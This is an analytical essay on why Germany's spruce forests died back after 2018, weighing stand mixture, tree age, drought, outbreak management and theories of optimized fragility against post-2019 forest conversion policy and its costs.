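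Mixed stands were still the most resilient overall because they resisted wind better and their spruces kept growing. Honkaniemi and colleagues measured resilience as growth minus losses, each relative to the amount of spruce wood the landscape would hold under the old climate. In mixed stands, spruce growth exceeded losses in every future climate except the hottest and driest, in which the average temperature rose from 8.6 °C to 12.8 °C and yearly rainfall fell from 794 to 645 mm. In the single block, losses exceeded growth in all of the warmer climates. The block had the coolest sites in the landscape, but the highest point was only 735 m above sea level.

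The amount of spruce also mattered. When its share rose fivefold, from 10% to 50%, under moderate warming, beetle damage in the mixed stands rose about elevenfold, so the risk to each spruce roughly doubled. In the single block, damage rose only about fivefold, in line with the amount of spruce. Beetles there already had other spruces on every side, even at the lower share.

These results depend partly on how far the modellers let the beetles fly, so it isn't surprising that gaps between spruces helped. The simulation shows how large the effect could be if beetles behave that way, though real beetles may sometimes travel farther.

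Field evidence suggests the same but is less precise. *Influence of management on susceptibility of Nordic boreal forests to damage*, a review, links the spread of outbreaks to how much spruce is in the landscape and how continuously it grows. For Germany, Wegler and colleagues cite reports that the recent damage mainly struck uniform conifer stands. Their map can't test this because it shows only the dominant canopy species.

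Satellite data may make mixed stands look safer than they are. If every spruce in a pure stand dies, the canopy disappears and the satellite records a loss, but if every spruce in a stand mixed with beech dies, the beech crowns remain and the satellite may record nothing. A fair comparison would require counting the spruces from the ground in both kinds of stand.

There is less evidence that mixture relieves drought stress. Rieder and colleagues found that mixed stands and canopy gaps softened the effects of drought, but this finding is for beech. *Growth resistance and resilience of mixed silver fir and Norway spruce forests* reports contrasting responses to mild and severe droughts. A benefit seen in an ordinary dry summer may therefore not last through a drought like that of 2018 to 2020. Growth also does not measure survival, since a spruce can grow well for years and still die in a beetle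 attack.

The Hungarian survey shows that where summers are hot enough, spruce can suffer heavy losses even outside pure stands. Lisztes-Szabó and colleagues excluded answers reporting more than 50 trees, so most of the spruces they counted stood alone or in small groups, yet many still died or fell ill. Mixing spruce with other species probably makes the most difference on sites where spruce can still survive the weather but not a large outbreak.

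### The age of the trees

A stand's age and the uniformity of its age are separate risks. Bark beetles usually choose trees older than 60, so a stand of 30-year-old spruces is fairly safe even if all its trees are the same age. Thirty years later, all of them become attractive to beetles at about the same time.

In two hypothetical districts, owners fell spruce at 100 years. In the first, the ages are evenly spread, so about 40% of the spruce area is older than 60 at any time. In the second, the owners planted all the spruce in 1950, so none of it was older than 60 in 2000, but all of it was in 2018. The second district would have looked safer than the first in a beetle outbreak in 2000 but much more dangerous in one in 2018.

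At Aneboda in Sweden, mostly larger trees died after the storm. Among spruces thinner than 20 cm, the share of dead trees stayed about the same in all four surveys. Size is only a rough guide to age, but the result supports the idea that a stand becomes more vulnerable as its trees mature.

Thonfeld and colleagues link the heavy losses to pure spruce stands of a single age, but their regression did not test this link because it included neither stand age nor the mixture within stands. The Austrian simulation by Honkaniemi and colleagues did not test the effect of age structure either. In every version of the landscape, the trees within each stand were the same age, and the ages of the stands were spread evenly from 0 to 100 years. Honkaniemi and colleagues suggest that placing young clumps of spruce next to old ones could slow the beetles further, but they did not test this.

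The age of the trees could explain part of the difference between regions. If foresters in one region had replanted large areas after the war while those in another had felled and planted steadily, the first region would have had more spruce at a vulnerable age in 2018. Testing this would require comparing the age of the spruce in each district before the outbreak with the share that died.

### Extreme weather and timing

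The weather was extreme enough to be a serious explanation by itself. *A first assessment of the impact of the extreme 2018 summer drought* reports that the average temperature in Central Europe from April to October 2018 was more than 3.3 °C above the long-term mean and 1.2 °C higher than in 2003. It also reports signs of severe drought stress in most of the important tree species in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

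Drought could lead to heavy beetle damage even without a storm, as it did in the Czech landscape that Das and colleagues studied. The landscape had no major storm damage between 2000 and 2021, yet beetles hit 44% of its spruce timber in those years. In the researchers' simulations of the same period, beetles hit 6.6% of the spruce timber when only storms could start a large outbreak, and 47.5% when drought could start one too.

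The result without the drought trigger is more informative than the result with it, because Das and colleagues had fitted the trigger's drought threshold to the real losses. Without the trigger, the modelled yearly losses still rose and fell at about the right times, but the model produced less than a sixth of the damage. Drought therefore probably helped start outbreaks as well as worsen them.

In that landscape, no year between 1961 and 1990 had crossed the threshold that Das and colleagues chose, so the weather of 2018 was outside the range that the older stands had experienced when young. The weather was only one of the causes. Spruce made up 57.7% of the trees there, mostly on sites outside its natural climate, and the same drought would have killed far fewer trees in a beech forest.

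Some forest scientists separate *predisposing* causes, which make a tree vulnerable over a long time, from *inciting* causes, which bring on its decline. Marano, Hiltner and colleagues used this distinction in a computer model of beech and spruce deaths in German forests, and added a bark beetle module for spruce. A stand's site, species mixture and age are predisposing causes, and a drought or storm is an inciting one. If the trees would have survived had either kind of cause been absent, it makes little sense to ask which one killed the forest.

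Weather may explain more of the difference between regions than long-term climate does. Two districts with the same average rainfall can have very different summers, and a storm can fell thousands of trees in one valley and none in the next. The regression by Thonfeld and colleagues used only averages, so such differences may account for some of the 61% of the variation it left unexplained.

Some of the difference in losses between states may be a matter of timing, because a forest that was still alive in 2024 had not necessarily escaped. In North Rhine-Westphalia and Saxony-Anhalt, canopy losses peaked early and then levelled off, while Bavaria's have remained fairly high in recent years. Wegler and colleagues warn that Bavaria could still lose as much spruce as the worst-hit regions if it has similar storms and droughts.

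Chance may have played a large part in which forests the beetles reached first. *Prediction of Canopy Cover Loss in German Spruce Forests* (2025) presents a model that predicts which spruce pixels in three badly damaged regions will lose their canopy the following year. Past losses nearby were a key predictor. When comparing a pixel that lost its canopy with one that kept it, the best version of the model gives the lost pixel the higher risk about 82% of the time.

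This fits the idea that an outbreak spreads from wherever it happens to start. Two forests with the same trees on the same soil could then fare very differently because a storm hit only one of them. But trees in neighbouring pixels also share soil, weather and stand age, so they might die one after another even if no beetles flew between them.

### Management of the outbreak

Some regions may have lost less because their foresters found and removed infested trees faster. A rough test is to compare the neighbouring districts of Sonneberg, in Thuringia, and Kronach, in Bavaria, which have different state forest authorities. Sonneberg lost 44.8% of its total forest canopy, and Kronach lost 35.2%, about seven times the Bavarian average.

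Kronach had heavy losses although most of Bavaria did not, so the state's rules or forest service are unlikely to explain Bavaria's low losses. However, Kronach and the district across the state border also differ in other ways, and private owners on both sides made their own decisions. Shared terrain and weather, and beetles crossing the border, seem to better explain why the two districts had similar losses.

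Comparing managed and unmanaged forests is difficult because management changes what the satellites measure. According to the 2025 study on predicting canopy loss, German foresters have a legal duty to fell trees in a buffer around each infested group, including some healthy ones. If beetles kill the spruces on 10 hectares in each of two forests, and crews clear a further 3 hectares around them in one forest, the satellite records 13 hectares of canopy loss there and at most 10 in the other. The managed forest looks worse at first, even if the felling later prevents a much larger loss.

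States have also been removing healthy spruce from low-lying sites to prepare for a warmer climate. Wegler and colleagues point out that their removal counts as canopy loss. Some of the loss in a badly hit region may therefore be a response to the outbreak rather than damage from it.

A simple comparison between cleared and uncleared areas would also understate any benefit of felling. Crews tend to go where the beetles are worst, so heavy felling and heavy losses will occur together whether or not the felling helps.

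In the Hunsrück-Hochwald National Park in western Germany, managers are removing spruces in some areas and leaving others to nature, according to DLR's *Bark beetle infestation in Hunsrück-Hochwald National Park*. The park seems a promising place to compare the two approaches because the weather is much the same across its 10,000 hectares. But the managers chose the areas as part of a long-term plan, so the two groups may have differed before the beetles came. Beetles can also fly from one group to the other.

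The Czech simulation gives only a hint of the effect of felling. Das and colleagues left all storm-felled trees in the simulated forest, while the real foresters took active measures against the beetles. The simulated outbreak stayed severe until 2021, but the real one peaked in 2019 and then subsided. Felling may have helped end it sooner, but Das and colleagues think the difference more likely comes from the outbreak length built into their model.

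### What a fair comparison would need

To measure the effect of past management, researchers would have to compare each pure spruce stand with a mixed one that had the same soil, altitude, age and weather. Both stands should also have been about equally far from the nearest infestation when the drought began. Repeating the comparison on warm and cool sites would show whether mixing species helps everywhere or only where the climate still suits spruce.

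The researchers would need to count dead spruces on the ground, record why crews had felled the missing ones, and measure how short of water the trees were. If spruces in mixed stands were as dry as those in pure stands but fewer of them died, the beetles probably had trouble finding them. If they were less dry, growing among other species may have helped them directly.

Beetles from one stand can infest the next, so a hundred dead stands in the Harz may reflect a single run of bad luck. Stands from many separate outbreaks would provide much stronger evidence than a large number from the same outbreak.

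Even well-matched pairs of stands could mislead, because foresters did not choose at random where to mix their stands. The comparison would understate the benefit of mixture if they started with the driest or most storm-damaged sites, and overstate it if they started on moist, fertile soil where young beech grew easily. Researchers would therefore need to know what each site was like before its owner decided what to plant.

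Thonfeld and colleagues could use existing data to repeat their regression with the share of spruce lost as the outcome, so that spruce-rich districts would no longer rank high just because they had more spruce to lose. Adding stand age, storm damage in 2017 and 2018, and the dryness of each summer would show how much of the difference between Saxony-Anhalt and Bavaria remains after accounting for the weather.

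## Whether past optimization created the fragility

Nobody has made such a comparison yet, so the claim that the pursuit of yield made Germany's forests fragile rests partly on theory. Ecologists and engineers have both argued that tuning a system to expected conditions leaves it vulnerable to unexpected ones. Their arguments describe how this could have happened in Germany, but they aren't evidence that it did.

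### Command and control

The ecologists' argument comes from *Command and control and the pathology of natural resource management* (Holling and Meffe, 1996). Holling and Meffe argue that when managers try to remove an ecosystem's natural fluctuations to secure a steady supply, the ecosystem loses resilience, so outside shocks lead to crises. Early success can make this worse, because agencies cut research and monitoring to concentrate on efficient control, while industry invests so heavily that society demands more control.

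German spruce forestry fits the first part of this account well. Foresters replaced many mixed woods with stands that varied little in species or age, and sawmills came to depend on conifers. The part about the agencies fits badly, because researchers kept measuring their experimental plots and state institutes published many of the warnings. In Baden-Württemberg, mixed stands have been a planning aim for new growth in public forests since 1970 and a binding one since 1979, according to *Importance of coniferous species in the portfolio*.

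It is hard to judge how strongly a partial match supports the theory. *The Pathology of Command and Control* says that even the works that popularized the theory state it inconsistently and informally. Without an agreed list of steps, such a theory is hard to test, even if examples are easy to find.

Holling and Meffe propose a "Golden Rule" that managers should keep the critical types and ranges of natural variation. The rule doesn't specify how much yield an owner should give up. A chapter in the National Academies' *Engineering Within Ecological Constraints* (1996) recommends flexible, adaptive and experimental management, which is difficult when one planting trial takes a century. Owners need an estimate of how much yield they would lose by making a forest more robust, and the engineers' theory can be used to calculate one, at least for an imaginary forest.

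### A forest tuned to its fires

The theory of highly optimized tolerance comes from the physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they start with a grid of 32 by 32 squares, each either empty or holding a tree. A spark lands on one square. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighbouring squares. The yield is the average share of squares that still hold a tree after the spark.

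If trees are placed at random on the grid, the yield rises with their number until they fill about 59% of the squares. Around that point the patches of trees join into one that crosses the grid, and a single spark can burn much of the forest.

A planner who knows where sparks tend to land can get a much higher yield. Carlson and Doyle added trees one at a time, each on the square that gave the highest expected yield. This produced a dense forest divided by firebreaks, with a yield above 0.9. The firebreaks were closer together where sparks were more common, so most fires were small and a few were very large.

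The design limits fires only if sparks land where the planner expected. If sparks start to land evenly across the grid, they hit the large patches more often, and large fires become more common than small ones. A single tree growing in a firebreak can also let a fire through. Trees scattered at random have no such weak points, but they give a much lower yield.

*Complexity and robustness* (2002) goes further and presents this mixture of robustness and fragility as inevitable in complex systems. But Carlson and Doyle describe their model as "at best remotely connected with forest management".

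### The price of tuning

A simpler version leaves out the map. Doyle and Carlson (2000), in *Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding*, sort disturbances into categories, each with a probability p. The planner has a limited amount of protection and gives each category a share r. The more protection a category gets, the smaller its loss l(r). He chooses the shares that minimize the expected loss,

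J = p₁l(r₁) + p₂l(r₂) + p₃l(r₃) + …

Suppose that a forest faces local storms, single dry summers and long droughts. Of every 100 disturbances, 90 are local storms, 9 are dry summers and 1 is a long drought. The planner has one unit of protection to divide, and each loss is 1/r. (All these numbers are invented.)

A little extra protection against one category reduces the expected loss at a rate of p/r². If this rate were higher for storms than for droughts, the planner could reduce the expected loss by moving protection from droughts to storms. The rates are therefore equal at the best division, which makes each share proportional to the square root of its category's probability. The square roots are 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1, so storms get 70% of the protection, dry summers 22% and long droughts 7%.

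The table compares this tuned division with an equal one and with one halfway between the two. In the third column, the probabilities of storms and long droughts are swapped, but the protection is unchanged.

| Division of protection | Expected loss as planned | Expected loss after the reversal | Loss in a long drought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 1.82 | 12.56 | 13.49 |
| Halfway | 2.11 | 4.76 | 4.91 |
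| Equal | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Tuning cuts the expected loss by almost 40% compared with equal division while the forecast holds, but after the reversal the tuned forest loses more than four times as much as the equally divided one.

A complete reversal is an extreme case, however. If long droughts become more common by replacing only storms, the tuned division still performs better until droughts make up about 11% of disturbances instead of 1%. Tuning is therefore not reckless in itself, since it can remain the better choice despite a fairly large error in the forecast.

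Doyle and Carlson's formula subtracts 1 from each of these losses, so that full protection means no loss, but the best division is the same. They use a steeper formula for forest fires because firebreaks are lines while fires burn areas, so doubling the number of firebreaks in both directions cuts each patch to a quarter of its size. If the loss is 1/r², the best shares are proportional to the cube root of the probability. The tuned forest's expected loss is then 4.32 as planned and 52.68 after the reversal. Equal division gives 9.00 in both cases, so the tuned forest does almost six times as badly when the forecast is wrong.

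The halfway division raises the planned loss by only 0.29 but cuts the loss after the reversal by more than 60%. Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, found a similar tradeoff in the fire model. They argued that maximizing yield is dangerous even when the forecast is right, because very large fires still happen too often, so they gave large losses extra weight. On a grid of 128 by 128 squares, this lowered the average yield from 0.904 to 0.900 with a fairly strong aversion to risk and to 0.888 with a stronger one, but no fire could then destroy the whole forest.

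Newman and colleagues suspected that such a forest would also cope better if the pattern of sparks changed, because its largest patches are smaller, but they did not test this. They also warned that safety could reduce yield more in other models.

Newman and colleagues' result does not remove the trade-off between robustness and performance. *Fragility Limits Performance in Complex Networks* (Pasqualetti, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the two cannot both be optimized in networks with linear dynamics. A forest with beetles is far from linear, but it probably has some trade-off too. Newman and colleagues' result suggests that the worst fragility comes from pursuing the last few percent of yield.

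### What counts as protection in a forest

*Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (Moritz, Morais and colleagues, 2005) describes the resources in a managed forest as the efforts people make to reduce average losses. In a spruce forest, these could include crews to clear infested trees, beeches between the spruces, gaps between spruce stands and trees of widely varying ages. They are limited because they cost money or take up land that could grow spruce.

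On this reading, much of German forestry's protection was against local damage. That part of the theory fits the dieback well, because crews and sawmills could cope with an ordinary storm but not with several dry years across Central Europe.

Other parts of the model fit the forest less well. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle explain that the categories affect one another only by drawing on the same total resources, so in the model, protection against storms does nothing against drought. In a real forest, beeches among the spruces can help against both wind and beetles, so preparing for common damage also gives some protection against a rare outbreak. The model also treats disturbances as independent, but in 2018 the fallen trees fed the beetles that attacked the drought-stressed ones.

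A bigger problem is that the foresters who chose spruce were not optimizing protection. In the theory, a tuned system resists common disturbances unusually well, but spruce suffered more than its share of ordinary storm and beetle damage long before 2018. A planter who chose it for its fast growth accepted less protection overall in return for more timber. In the worked example, halving total protection doubles every loss, so the expected loss rises from 1.82 to 3.64 even with a perfect forecast.

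*Dynamic Resource Allocation in Disaster Response* describes the theory more broadly, as a compromise between yield, the cost of resources and tolerance of risk. That definition would also cover the decision to plant spruce, but it covers almost any business decision, so it explains less about forests. Highly optimized tolerance fits how foresters dealt with damage better than it fits their choice of tree.

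The theory's statistical support does not show that planning made planted forests fragile either, because the pattern of fire sizes it predicts also occurs in wild forests. Doyle and Carlson found that their predicted fire sizes closely matched records of 4,284 fires on land managed by the US Fish and Wildlife Service. As in the model, a few huge fires can do most of the damage. Moritz and colleagues report that in California's Los Padres National Forest, the 15 largest of about 800 fires accounted for half of the total area burned. But Doyle and Carlson note that fire sizes look much the same in historical records of fires that people did nothing to stop, and Moritz and colleagues say that the theory can apply without any optimization.

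### Whether planting spruce was a mistake

A decision can turn out badly without having been a mistake, so a fair judgment of the planters depends on what they could reasonably have expected to earn and lose.

Suppose that a hectare of spruce earns €30,000 if it survives to harvest and €5,000 if drought and beetles destroy it. A mixed stand earns €20,000 if there is no disaster and €15,000 if there is one. These figures are invented too. If the chance of disaster is q, the expected income in euros is

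spruce: 30,000 − 25,000q
mixture: 20,000 − 5,000q

Spruce and the mixture earn the same on average when q, the chance of a disaster, is 50%, so an owner who cares only about average income should plant spruce unless a disaster is more likely than not. If the chance is 20%, spruce earns €25,000 on average and the mixture €19,000.

The break-even point depends on several assumptions, and the table changes them one at a time. A higher figure favours spruce.

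| Assumption | Break-even chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Owner cares only about average income | 50% |
| Disaster half as likely in the mixture | 44% |
| Spruce pays after 80 years, mixture after 100, at 2% interest | 76% |
| Cautious owner | 27% |
| Very cautious owner | 11% |

Discounting, which gives less weight to later income, does not affect the comparison if both stands pay at the same time, because it shrinks all four amounts by the same proportion. It favours spruce if spruce is ready for harvest sooner. It also reduces the value of preventing a distant loss. At 2% interest, a loss of €25,000 in 80 years is equivalent to about €5,100 today, so removing a 20% chance of it is worth about €1,000 per hectare at planting. A fence to keep deer away from young beeches might cost that much.

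Caution has the opposite effect. The cautious owner in the table gets the same satisfaction from each doubling of his income (a logarithmic utility function). He minds falling from €15,000 to €5,000 far more than he enjoys rising from €20,000 to €30,000. The very cautious owner gives even more weight to low incomes (a utility of −1/x for an income of x). Both calculations treat the hectare as the owner's only source of income. An owner with a salary and a small wood has less reason to be cautious, so he would be closer to the first row.

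Correlated failure makes risk harder to share. Suppose the chance of disaster is 30%. If stands fail independently, many spruce owners can pay into a common fund and each can count on roughly the average of €22,500, which is better than the mixture's average of €18,500 even for a cautious owner. If all the stands fail together, the fund runs out just when everyone needs it. Each owner then bears the whole risk of their own stand, and a cautious one is better off with the mixture.

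A general failure also lowers the price of damaged wood. If it reduces the income after a disaster to €2,000 for spruce and €13,000 for the mixture, the cautious owner's break-even point falls from 27% to 18%. The break-even point for an owner who cares only about the average falls only slightly, from 50% to 48%.

It is harder to say which side of these thresholds a planter in 1950 was on. A 50% chance of disaster over a hundred years corresponds to one disaster on the same site about every 145 years, and a 27% chance to one about every 320 years. Nobody could have estimated how often such rare events occur from a few decades of records. Planting spruce on a cool, moist site looks like a reasonable bet for an owner with other income. It was much harder to justify for a family that lived off its forest, especially on a warm site where dry summers had already slowed the trees' growth.

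### What forest economists found

Many foresters may never have made such a calculation. The Technical University of Munich said in 2008 that classical forestry chose trees mainly for how much timber they produced, how good it was and how fast they grew, and often ignored risks because foresters had no good way to evaluate them. This supports the view that foresters optimized for yield and left out risk. However, the university was presenting its own researchers' new methods, so it may have made older practice look cruder than it was.

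One of those researchers was the forest economist Thomas Knoke. Knoke and Seifert (2008) modelled the income from pure and mixed stands of spruce and beech, and tested what happens if the two species affect each other's growth, timber quality and resistance to damage. Greater resistance mattered most and the change in growth least. With all three effects included, the financial risk was significantly lower than without them. Mixed stands with more than 60% spruce even earned more than the most profitable pure stand.

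In the invented example above, the owner accepts a lower income in exchange for safety. Knoke and Seifert's result suggests that a modest share of beech could have given him both more income and more safety. If they are right, pure spruce was not the best choice even for an owner who cared only about money, and part of the forest's fragility came from optimizing badly.

The most profitable stands were still mostly spruce, however. If every owner had followed this result, Germany would have entered the drought with a lot of spruce, even if it was mixed with other trees. Knoke and Seifert published ten years before the outbreak, so their model could not include its death rates or the collapse in timber prices.

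Later work makes the case for beech less clear. *Economic impact of growth effects in mixed stands of Norway spruce* (2019) measures risk by Value-at-Risk, which here is the income an owner can count on in, say, 95% of cases. More beech raised this figure if the mixed stands grew faster than pure ones. But the best mix for a more cautious owner tended to contain more spruce, even though spruce was physically at greater risk, because Value-at-Risk depends on both the average return and its variation.

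The choice of risk measure can matter a great deal. In the invented example, if the chance of disaster is 4%, an owner would get at least €30,000 from spruce and €20,000 from the mixture in 95% of cases. If the chance is 6%, those figures fall to €5,000 and €15,000. Value-at-Risk at this level ignores how bad the worst 5% of cases are, so it can rank the riskier tree higher until the chance of disaster passes 5%. A real simulation has many possible outcomes, so the result need not change so sharply. Still, a quite cautious owner using a respectable measure of risk could end up with more spruce.

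### Objections to the optimization reading

Emergency replanting after the war left foresters little to optimize, but the age group that includes much of the postwar planting covered only a quarter of the conifer area in 2012. Baden-Württemberg's 1970 planning aim also shows that a large public forest owner considered mixed stands practical while the postwar stands were still young.

Specialists knew of the danger, which weakens the claim that the fragility was hidden, but the forest may still have been optimized. The planner in the worked example knows exactly how often long droughts occur and still accepts a loss of 13.49 when one comes, because preparing for it would sacrifice too much in ordinary years.

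A drought that comes once in 250 years on average can still be worth preparing for, because a stand that has to live for a hundred years has a 33% chance of going through one. That chance is below the break-even point for an owner who cares only about average income, but above it for a cautious owner. The 250-year figure for this drought describes how large an area of Europe it affected, not how often an owner should expect one like it on his own land. Warming can make such droughts more common.

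Many planted spruce forests, including most of those in Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg, were still standing in 2024. Their survival does not prove that they are robust, because a fragile forest can do well until the wrong conditions arrive. But the claim that optimization made forests fragile becomes untestable if dead stands count as proof and surviving ones are explained away as lucky so far.

If past optimization created the fragility, pure, even-aged stands should have lost a larger share of their spruce than comparable mixed stands. The evidence on mixture suggests this, but the clearest results come from simulations. Some plantations survived, which is evidence against the stronger claim that planting spruce for yield was enough to kill a forest.

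### Optimizing, forecasting and adapting

Optimizing, a poor forecast and a failure to adapt can all lead to the same dead forest, and the worked example helps to separate them. When the forecast is right, the tuned forest has the lowest possible expected loss, 1.82, but a long drought still causes a loss of 13.49. The planner has made no error, so that fragility comes from optimizing. When droughts become as common as storms used to be, the expected loss rises to 12.56. A planner who had foreseen this would have divided the protection differently and kept the expected loss at 1.82, so the increase comes from the poor forecast.

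The planner may also notice the change and start moving protection from storms to droughts. Moving a fifth of the way to the new best division reduces the expected loss from 12.56 to 4.92. If he could have done this but didn't, the extra loss comes from his failure to adapt.

A wrong forecast of the climate probably explains only part of the fragility of Germany's spruce forests. The storms of the 1990s did great damage to spruce when the climate had changed less from the one the planters knew. Some of the remaining fragility came from the tree's shallow roots, which spruce would have had in any kind of stand. The rest came from foresters' choice to grow so much spruce close together, at similar ages.

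The planters wrongly expected the climate to stay the same. People with no interest in timber could have made the same mistake. It would be unfair to blame foresters for missing the warming before scientists could project it.

Germany had a usable forecast from 2007, at least of the direction of change, but acted on it slowly. At the yearly rates that Petercord cites, it converted about 240,000 hectares of forest over the eleven years to 2018 but needed to convert over a million. Much of the additional area would still have had old spruces standing over small trees, and the beetles could have killed those spruces. Faster conversion from 2007 would have left more young forest after the outbreak, but it would have come too late to save most of the old trees.

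The evidence best supports a limited version of the claim. Growing spruce in large, dense blocks probably made the losses worse, and on warm sites it was too risky for anyone who depended on the income. But without the warming and the long drought, many of these stands would probably have reached harvest, and their owners would have earned more than their neighbours with mixed forests.

The pursuit of yield also made it harder to adapt. In the worked example, moving protection from storms to droughts requires no sacrifice, but a German owner who moved away from spruce gave up income in a market built around conifers. Holling and Meffe's account fits the case better on this point than the engineers' model, because Holling and Meffe expected industry's investment to tie people to the system that had made them vulnerable.

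## Forest conversion since 2019 and the choice of trees for an uncertain climate

By 2019, beetles had killed the spruce of many owners who had put off converting their forests. These owners now had to decide what should grow on the land for the next hundred years, often with less income than before.

The federal forest act leaves most of the detail to the states, and Germany has hardly any nationwide standards of good forestry practice, as Kehl and Revermann (2024) explain in *Naturgemäßer Waldumbau in Zeiten des Klimawandels*, a report for the German parliament. The federal government therefore could not decide which trees were planted, and its policy after 2019 relied largely on funding.

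### Federal money for owners

The government held a national forest summit in 2019, and from 2020 a new form of aid, financed jointly by the federal government and the states, shifted conversion funding toward private and communal forests. *FW-R-1*, an indicator from the federal environment agency (Umweltbundesamt), tracks this spending. From 2011 to 2020, almost 57% of it went to forests owned by the states, which make up 29% of the forest area. Private and communal forests, with about 67% of the area, received about 40%. In 2020 alone, however, private and communal owners received 62%.

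The change made sense because conversion had advanced least in private forests. Money alone may not reach all these owners, though. About 65,000 people become private forest owners each year through property transfers, according to a survey that Bauhus and colleagues cite, so foresters have to keep explaining the problem to new owners.

Aid for replanting mostly pays for damage that has already happened. Bauhus, in *Anpassungsfähige Wälder*, suggests also paying owners to make their forests more adaptable, with money from the federal climate fund and the carbon tax. According to him, the government's climate programme for 2022 includes €200 million for this.

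That year the government also introduced a payment for "climate-adapted forest management". Bauhus and colleagues report that it takes 75,000 hectares out of timber use for 20 years. They cite an official projection that this will save about 0.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year up to 2030. The climate law requires forests and other land to take up 25 million tonnes a year by then, so the set-aside land would contribute less than 2% of the target. The payment also doesn't necessarily lead to conversion, because an unharvested spruce stand can remain spruce.

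### Bavaria and Schleswig-Holstein

The Bavarian State Forests, one of the largest forest owners in Central Europe, aim for mixed stands in which at least 30% of the trees are broadleaves or conifers that suit the site, such as silver fir. In 2018 they counted 19,000 hectares of spruce aged 40 to 80 and 87,000 hectares of older spruce and pine that did not meet this standard. After subtracting 7,000 hectares in the mountains where conifers grow naturally, they had 99,000 hectares to convert.

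Kehl and Revermann report a conversion pace of about 7,000 hectares a year, which would have completed the work in 2032. The enterprise then sped up to 8,000 hectares a year and now expects to finish in 2030. Its foresters sow or plant only about 2,000 hectares a year, and about three quarters of the new trees come up by themselves.

This programme is quick partly because its target is modest. A stand can meet it and still be 70% spruce. If a drought killed all the spruce, less than a third of the stand's trees would remain, though younger trees might already be growing underneath.

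Schleswig-Holstein puts more weight on the choice of species. The foreword to the Nordwestdeutsche Forstliche Versuchsanstalt's *Waldzustandsbericht für Schleswig-Holstein* (2021) gives trees native to the site a central role and calls for more genetic variety within these species to help them adapt. This is a cautious policy for a state that lost relatively little spruce, and it would be harder to follow in districts where the native trees are also dying.

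### How much forest needs converting

In 2021, researchers at the Thünen Institute, a federal research institute, estimated that Germany urgently needed to convert about 2.2 million hectares of spruce forest and 620,000 hectares of beech forest. Most of this spruce grows on the lower and middle slopes of the low mountain ranges, and this beech grows mainly on lime-rich sites.

The estimate shows how far the drought had changed opinions about spruce. An earlier assessment had put only 12.5% of spruce stands at high or very high risk from drought and beetles. The new estimate for spruce equals about 80% of the area that spruce covered in the 2012 inventory. (The comparison is rough, because a spruce forest also contains other trees and a stand may need converting without being at high risk.)

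Bolte, Danescu and colleagues (2022), in *Klimawandel*, give the same yearly figures as Petercord: 95,000 hectares of conversion needed and 22,000 achieved. The 95,000 is roughly the 2.82 million hectares divided by 30 years. At 22,000 hectares a year, the work would take 128 years. The 95,000 hectares also seem to leave out land where the trees had already died, which Kehl and Revermann put at 400,000 hectares or more in one passage and at least 500,000 in another.

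Bolte and colleagues estimate the cost up to 2050 at €13 billion to €43 billion. If that covers all 2.82 million hectares, it is about €4,600 to €15,200 per hectare. The €200 million in the 2022 programme would then pay for 13,000 to 43,000 hectares, which even at the lowest cost is well short of the area that needs converting each year.

The German Forestry Council, an industry body, put the damage from the three drought years at €15 billion, according to the Science Media Center's *Wie gelingt der klimaresiliente Umbau der Wälder?* (2022). Conversion could therefore cost less than that damage or almost three times as much, and it would prevent only part of the future damage.

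### Whether conversion has sped up

The gap between 22,000 and 95,000 hectares depends partly on what counts as conversion. The Umweltbundesamt estimates some of the spending in state forests by multiplying a standard cost by the area that foresters sowed or planted. If only that area counted, the Bavarian State Forests would convert about 2,000 hectares a year instead of 7,000. If the national figure of 22,000 hectares also leaves out natural regrowth, the real gap is smaller.

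It is also unclear how much of the recent change in the forest came from policy. BMEL attributes the 7% growth in the area of broadleaved trees between 2012 and 2022 mainly to active conversion. Bauhus and colleagues attribute more of it to the drought, because young broadleaves replaced dead spruce.

A rough calculation supports the second view. Broadleaves gained 313,000 hectares over the ten years. At 22,000 hectares a year, conversion would have covered 220,000 hectares. That would explain 70% of the gain if all of it had changed from pure conifers to pure broadleaves, or 35% if the new stands were half conifers. The calculation assumes that the old pace continued and that the 22,000 hectares cover all conversion, which may not be true. The inventory can't settle the matter, because the teams did not record what managers had done.

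The area of forest dominated by broadleaves grew by 9.9% nationally but shrank by 2.1% in private holdings of more than 1,000 hectares. Owners of these large holdings are more likely to depend on timber for their income, and sawmills still mostly want conifers. One model that Bauhus and colleagues cite already shows regional shortages of German softwood alongside a surplus of hardwood. The government wants fewer conifers, but it is also promoting timber construction, which mainly uses softwood.

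Bauhus and colleagues see the land where trees died as a very good opportunity to speed up conversion. But they warn that spruce could dominate much of it again unless owners invest in other species and hunters keep deer numbers down.

### How foresters choose a tree for a site

A forester who wants to replace spruce first has to know how much water the site will offer. A soil map shows how much the ground can store, and a climate projection gives future rainfall and evaporation. A simple water balance for the growing season combines them:

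W = S + P − E

S is the water stored within reach of the roots in spring, P is the rain that falls during the season, and E is the amount that would evaporate if the ground never dried out. All are in millimetres.

Two sites a few hundred metres apart can need different trees because their soils store different amounts of water, which a map of average temperature and rainfall would not show. As an invented example, suppose a shallow soil stores 120 mm, the season brings 380 mm of rain, and 450 mm could evaporate. This leaves a surplus of 50 mm. If rainfall drops to 350 mm and potential evaporation rises to 520 mm, the shallow soil has a deficit of 50 mm. A deep loam nearby that stores 220 mm would still have a surplus of 50 mm in the new climate, the same as the shallow soil has today.

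A suitability model then compares the site with the conditions in which each species has grown well or died. It usually also includes nutrients, frost and waterlogging. The forester picks a mixture from the resulting list of suitable species, often one main species and several companions that tolerate its shade.

This improves on the climate envelopes of 2007, which left out soil and the difference between summer and winter rain. But the water balance assumes that the soil refills every winter, and Bolte and colleagues report that in 2018–2020 it often did not. If the shallow soil in the example refills only halfway, its balance drops from 50 mm to −10 mm even in today's climate. A model that treats each year separately can miss the danger of several dry years in a row.

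Models of this kind also can't predict new diseases. Germany's ash forests lost 22% of their area between 2012 and 2022 because of a fungus introduced from abroad, a loss that no one could have foreseen from soil and climate alone.

### The danger of relying on one forecast

Earlier foresters assumed that the climate would stay the same. Choosing the best tree for one climate projection repeats part of their mistake, because it also relies on a single expected climate.

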